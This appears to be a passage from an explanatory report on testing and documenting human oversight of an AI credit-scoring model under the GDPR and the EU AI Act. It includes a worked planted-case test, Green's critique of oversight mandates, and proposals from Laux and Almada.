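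Perceived fairness still matters in practice, because people who expect no real answer may never contest a decision. Yurrita and colleagues warn that human intervention can end up merely confirming the system's output. If the lender surveys applicants about fairness, it should also include contested refusals in the random sample that someone other than its reviewers examines.

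## Showing that oversight works: tests, assessments and the case against relying on it

Applicants can feel fairly treated even if reviewers don't correct mistakes, so the lender needs other evidence to show an authority. It must write down part of that evidence before it uses the scoring model, and the software company must do the same before it sells the model.

### Three assessments and who writes them

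Under Article 35 GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. One of the GDPR's examples is a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which describes credit scoring. The decisions need only be based on the evaluation, not solely on it, so a lender must write the assessment even if its staff examine every refusal. If a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, the lender must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing.

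Article 27 of the AI Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer with an AI recruitment system normally doesn't have to write one, but a lender that uses AI for credit scoring does, from December 2027. According to *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, the part of the assessment on oversight must cover how the deployer implements the oversight measures, its internal governance and its complaint mechanisms.

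The provider is responsible for the conformity assessment. Buscemi and colleagues describe two routes, internal control and assessment by a notified body, which is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for this work. Credit scoring systems follow the internal route, so the software company checks its own product against Article 14 and signs a declaration that it conforms. Nobody outside the company has to check before the first sale whether a loan officer could really oversee the model.

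| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Lender, as controller | Lender, as deployer | Software company, as provider |
| When | Before processing starts, and again when the risks change | Before first use, and again when the facts change | Before the first sale, and again after a substantial modification |
| Who receives it | The data protection authority, on request or if a high risk remains | The market surveillance authority, which receives the results | Authorities, on request |
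| What the author can reuse | The provider's instructions for use | The data protection impact assessment, and earlier assessments of similar uses | Evidence from earlier versions, if it is still valid |

The lender can probably combine its two assessments. Article 27 already allows the fundamental rights assessment to build on the data protection one. Roccia reports that the forthcoming joint guidelines could allow a single document for both, and that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, expected them to address the question. Pažereckaitė added that an organisation that needs the fundamental rights assessment will most likely also need the data protection one, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

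The lender can't copy the software company's work in the same way, because the company doesn't know who reviews refusals or how long they have. The company may also lack information about its own system. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a list of questions for providers preparing a conformity assessment. They found that a provider that builds on another company's general-purpose model may be unable to get the technical evidence it needs, which makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the system. If a scoring company does not know when its underlying model fails, the lender's assessments will lack that information too.

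A sentence in the lender's assessment such as "a loan officer reviews the model's recommendations" would be true but nearly useless. A better entry would record that the model wrongly refuses about 300 applicants a month, that two reviewers examine the 1,000 least certain refusals and correct about 140 errors, and that about 160 remain. An authority can then ask whether 160 is acceptable and how the lender knows that reviewers correct about 140.

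### Standards and guidelines that are still in draft

The AI Act doesn't state what evidence of effective oversight is enough. Harmonised standards, which translate legal requirements into technical specifications, are supposed to help. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities must presume a system satisfies the law if it complies with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, which shifts the burden of proof to them. The Commission reviews each finished standard before listing it.

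The standard on human oversight is at an earlier stage. The German standards institute, DIN, published the European draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it will help the software company more than the lender. It has separate clauses on making overseers aware of automation bias and on testing for it. If the final version keeps both, providers that want the presumption will find it harder to argue that a warning in the manual is enough. Other clauses cover situations where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and limits on how much risk a provider may leave for the deployer's measures to address.

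A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), gives guidance on human oversight, but following it would not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together are also unfinished. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*, reported in March that the Commission expected to publish a draft for consultation in the coming months. In June, Roccia still said only that it "could come soon", and no draft appears to have been published by early December. Pažereckaitė said the topics include transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability. It is unclear whether the guidelines will also explain how human intervention under Article 22 GDPR relates to oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, which is what the lender would most like to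 know.

### Checklists and experiments

Until there is a standard, an organisation has to choose its own way of checking its oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two options.

One way to assess oversight is with a checklist. An auditor confirms, for example, that the overseer has been trained on the system's limits and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but a clerk who confirms 200 refusals a day could pass every check. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, because auditors could always add another item about skills, working hours or screen layout.

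The other option is to test real overseers. They work with the system for a set time, and researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right ones. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it requires people who can design and interpret such studies. The results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible.

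Existing tools mostly check documents and procedures. Buscemi and colleagues translated the AI Act's requirements into two kinds of verification activity: controls, which check processes and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system performs. Five of the seven activities for technical robustness are tests, such as stress testing and checking calibration, but all seven for human oversight are controls. An assessor confirms that operators can supervise the system and take over manually, and that tamper-evident logs exist. Three of the seven oversight controls concern the choices of the system's users, such as consent and opting out, and have little to do with overseers. The mapping isn't meant to be exhaustive, but a company that followed it literally could show that its manual override works without testing whether operators use it at the right time.

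The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions, and the EDPS stresses that it is not a formal test of compliance. Many items are about documents and training, but others require measurement. Under these, organisations should track how many errors their overseers detect and how often they override the system. They should also plant anomalies, record how accurately and quickly people respond, and periodically have people decide without the system's help.

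The override rate is the easiest of these figures to collect, but DLA Piper points out that a low rate alone doesn't show whether the system is excellent or reviewers rely on it too much. To calculate a detection rate, the lender needs cases with known answers.

### A test with 200 planted cases

Suppose the lender prepares 200 refusals, of which experienced staff have established that 150 are correct and 50 are wrong. If each reviewer gets one planted case a day, the test takes five months and about 67 hours of review time. The reviewers catch 35 of the 50 wrong refusals and overturn seven or eight of the 150 correct ones (5%).

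The catch rate is 35 ÷ 50, or 70%. But 50 cases are a small sample, and with another 50 the reviewers might have caught 31 or 39. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the result could vary by chance. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of wrong cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

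For *p* = 0.70 and *n* = 50, this gives 0.686 ± 0.123, or about 56% to 81%. If the lender repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

If undue reliance had cut the catch rate to 35%, a result of 35 out of 50 would be extremely unlikely. The lender therefore has good evidence, of a kind Uber could not produce in Amsterdam, that its reviewers are not simply confirming what the model recommends.

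But the interval is too wide for finer conclusions. The reviewers might be correcting anywhere from about 112 to 162 of the 200 wrong refusals in the queue of least certain cases each month. To narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side, the lender would need about 320 wrong cases, which means planting nearly 1,300 cases in the same mix. Reviewing those would take about 430 hours, more than its total review time for a month.

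The share of correct refusals that reviewers overturn matters as much, and it could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. In a random sample of 1,000 real refusals, 100 of them wrong, reviewers with the measured error rates would reduce mistakes from 100 to 75. At the worst end of both intervals, they would miss 44 wrong refusals and overturn 90 correct ones, leaving 134 mistakes. Both rates are unlikely to be that bad at once, but the test does not rule out that reviewing random cases does more harm than good, if both kinds of mistake count equally. Among the 1,000 least certain refusals, reviewers with the same pessimistic rates would still reduce mistakes from 200 to 168. The lender can therefore be more confident that reviewing the least certain cases helps than that reviewing random ones does.

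More planted cases would not remove some other limits:

- The test contains only errors that somebody at the lender already understands. If nobody had noticed that the model ignores second jobs, no planted case would cover it.
- A quarter of the planted refusals are wrong, compared with a tenth of all refusals. In the test, more than four in five reversals are right. In a random sample of real refusals, only 70 of 115 would be.
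- An average can hide a weak reviewer. If one caught 22 of 25 wrong refusals and the other 13 of 25, the total would still be 35.
- The result says nothing about the 100 wrong refusals a month that never reach a reviewer.

The lender also has to decide who establishes the correct answer. The answer is easy to establish for a misplaced comma, but not for the trainee doctor whom the model marked down for moving often. Langer and colleagues raise the same problem for fairness, because a system cannot satisfy every definition of it at once. The lender should leave disputed cases out of the catch rate and discuss them separately.

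Comparing two interfaces takes still more cases. A researcher needs about 290 wrong cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%. A lender with two reviewers will never manage that, but a software company with 50 customers could if they took part. It would therefore be sensible for the company to test the design and each lender to test its own staff. The lender should ask for the company's results before buying the software.

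### Testing more than single decisions

Planted cases test whether reviewers can correct individual refusals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a broader framework that helps to show what else the lender should test. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and measures effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

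The framework separates the task from its oversight. At the lender, the task layer contains the model, the applications and any staff who use the model to decide on them. The oversight layer contains the people who monitor the task layer, their tools, the rules they follow and the time they have. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight further. In real-time oversight, someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns over days or weeks and change the model or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

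The lender can test systemic oversight without planting applications. It could show the oversight manager a simulated daily report in which recommended refusals have risen from 150 to 225, and measure how long it takes somebody to hold the letters. To test compliance oversight, it could give the data protection officer ten decision records, three of them with no evidence of a real review, and see whether the officer finds those three.

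Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they find bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they rely on the system when it is right and intervene when it is wrong, to the point where people and system together do better than either alone.

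The lender's test measures error detection. To test a handover, the lender could switch the model off for a day and see whether staff decide the urgent applications in time. To test synergy, it also needs to see how reviewers do without the model's help. On the 200 planted refusals, the model alone is wrong 50 times, and the reviewers working with it are wrong 22 or 23 times. Suppose the reviewers decide 200 similar applications without seeing any recommendation, mixed with approvals so that they can't guess what the model recommended. If they make 30 mistakes, the combination is better than either alone. If they make only 15, the recommendation is making them worse, and the lender should stop showing it to them before they decide.

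This framework is a way of organising the work, but nobody has yet shown that it helps organisations catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues accept that human oversight may sometimes be impossible, and cite the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green, who thinks it usually is.

### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". By oversight, Green means a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular result. The argument runs as follows:

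1. Governments justify using risky algorithms by requiring a person to correct their errors and biases and to allow for individual circumstances.
2. The evidence shows that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The requirement therefore does not give the protection that justified using the algorithm.
4. It still makes the algorithm look safe, and moves the blame for harm from those who chose it to those who operate it.
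5. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight to make an algorithm acceptable.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system, and the experiments on explanations by Bansal, Jacobs and their colleagues. When people disagree with an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The way organisations adopt algorithms is another reason for pessimism. They often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then expect the same staff to notice when it is wrong.

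Later evidence partly supports Green. In the mammography and hiring experiments, wrong or biased advice affected even experienced people and people who had been warned. But the recruiters at Jobindex corrected part of their AI's imbalance, and Green also mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is therefore too general. Their ability to do so depends on whether they have information that the algorithm lacks, which errors they are looking for and which cases they see. The judges' decisions may also reflect their priorities or fear of blame, not only an inability to recognise a bad score.

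Green accepts that better design may help and calls how much it can help an open empirical question. Green lists promising methods, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. But Green doubts that design can solve the whole problem, because policymakers want both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of discretion without deciding which should prevail.

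The fourth step, about legitimacy and blame, does not depend on how well people perform. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The police chief and the three companies behind the technology all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that if a system is unjust in itself, even perfect reviewers would make matters worse, because they would make it harder to argue for abolishing the system.

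EU law gives some support to this concern. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, notes that the oversight required by the AI Act is also meant to build trust in AI and so encourage people and organisations to adopt it. This is misleading if the oversight doesn't work. However, oversight is only one of the Act's several requirements, so a provider can't sell an inaccurate system just because someone watches it. The EDPS similarly says in its checklist that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its developers have dealt with the risks.

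The lender's reviewers correct about 140 wrong refusals a month. If the software company made the model count income from second jobs, that change alone would prevent 150 a month without any review time. Green is right that the lender should fix the model before it praises its reviewers. But someone first had to discover that the model ignores second jobs, and a reviewer with a full file or an applicant with a payslip is more likely to notice this than someone reading the company's accuracy report.

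### Institutional oversight and institutionalised distrust

Under Green's alternative, institutional oversight, a public agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in a decision. The proposal rules out uses that violate fundamental rights. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm, though Green does not propose letting it decide alone. In cases between these two, the agency should use the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves people's decisions.

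The experiments would start with laypeople, because such studies are quick and cheap, and continue with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor oversight after adoption. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green models this approval on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

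For the lender, this would mean running its 200-case test before buying the model instead of afterwards. The public half of the proposal has no real equivalent, because the lender must notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its fundamental rights assessment, but the authority does not have to approve them and applicants have no vote. The proposal also needs people who can judge the evidence, because a council that approves every report would legitimise a bad system just as a careless reviewer does.

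Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from similar doubts. Overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. But Laux concludes that organisations should design the role on the assumption that overseers may fail, and not give it up. The idea comes from democratic theory. Citizens can reasonably trust a government partly because elections, courts and limited powers do not depend on trusting whoever holds office. Laux derives six principles from this, which the lender could apply as follows:

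- **Justification.** Reviewers give reasons for confirming a refusal as well as for overturning it.
- **Periodical mandates.** The lender appoints reviewers for a year and renews the appointment only after looking at their test results.
- **Collective decisions.** More than one person decides difficult cases.
- **Limited competence.** A reviewer can overturn a refusal but cannot change the cut-off score.
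- **Justiciability and accountability.** Applicants can challenge a review, and someone answers for its quality.
- **Transparency.** The lender publishes its catch rate and its estimate of the errors that remain.

These principles address Green's worry about blame better than his worry about competence. If the lender publishes that about 160 wrong refusals a month remain, it can hardly blame a reviewer for errors it had already accepted. But adding a reviewer doesn't help if both people miss an omitted second job, and a yearly appointment doesn't make anyone more attentive. The principles rest on an analogy with political institutions, so the lender would still need experiments to find out which ones improve its results. Applying them also takes more of the 333 hours. They do not answer the question Green puts first, which is whether the organisation should use the system at all.

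### What engineers decide when they turn law into code

A different objection applies even to oversight that performs well in tests. Marco Almada, who proposed contestability by design, argues that regulation by design, in which a law requires developers to build a legal standard into software, gives developers some of the power to decide what that standard means.

A judge can decide whether human involvement was "meaningful" even in a case nobody foresaw, but software needs a condition it can check. The lender's developers might count a review as meaningful if the file was open for 20 minutes and the reviewer filled in the field for reasons. Under this test, a reviewer who finds a misplaced comma after two minutes would fail, and one who leaves the file open over lunch and pastes in a sentence would pass.

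Code also fixes an interpretation of the law at the time it is written. A developer who built a review system in 2022 could reasonably have treated the loan refusal as the only decision that mattered. The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 meant that some credit scores also counted as decisions. The legal standard changed without an amendment to the GDPR, but the software would have kept applying the old one until someone rewrote it.

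Code can also make a choice look like a technical setting. In the lender's rule for referring cases to a person, for example, the cost assigned to a wrong refusal helps determine how many applicants get a human review. Applicants who don't know this setting exists can't object to it.

Punzi and colleagues cite Almada and Nicolas Petit for the view that some features of traditional product safety rules are hard to reconcile with protecting fundamental rights. An engineer can test whether a lift's brakes hold a certain weight, but no comparable measurement settles whether a lender gave someone's argument a fair hearing.

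Harmonised standards move part of this translation from individual developers to committees, which makes it more consistent but not necessarily more open. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, called for the Commission to publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards, and for their committees' minutes and working documents to be public. Openness matters more for standards on oversight than for those on plugs or cables, because the experts also help decide how much human attention a refused applicant is owed.

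The lender still has reason to build its legal duties into its software. It handles 10,000 applications a month, and the software will contain a threshold even if nobody chooses one deliberately. The lender can keep these choices visible and easy to change. Its impact assessment can list each such number, who chose it and why, and when the lender will reconsider it. Reviewers should be able to depart from a rule that makes no sense in a particular case, as long as they record why. An authority can then dispute a specific choice, for example if it thinks 20 minutes is too little or the wrong thing to measure.
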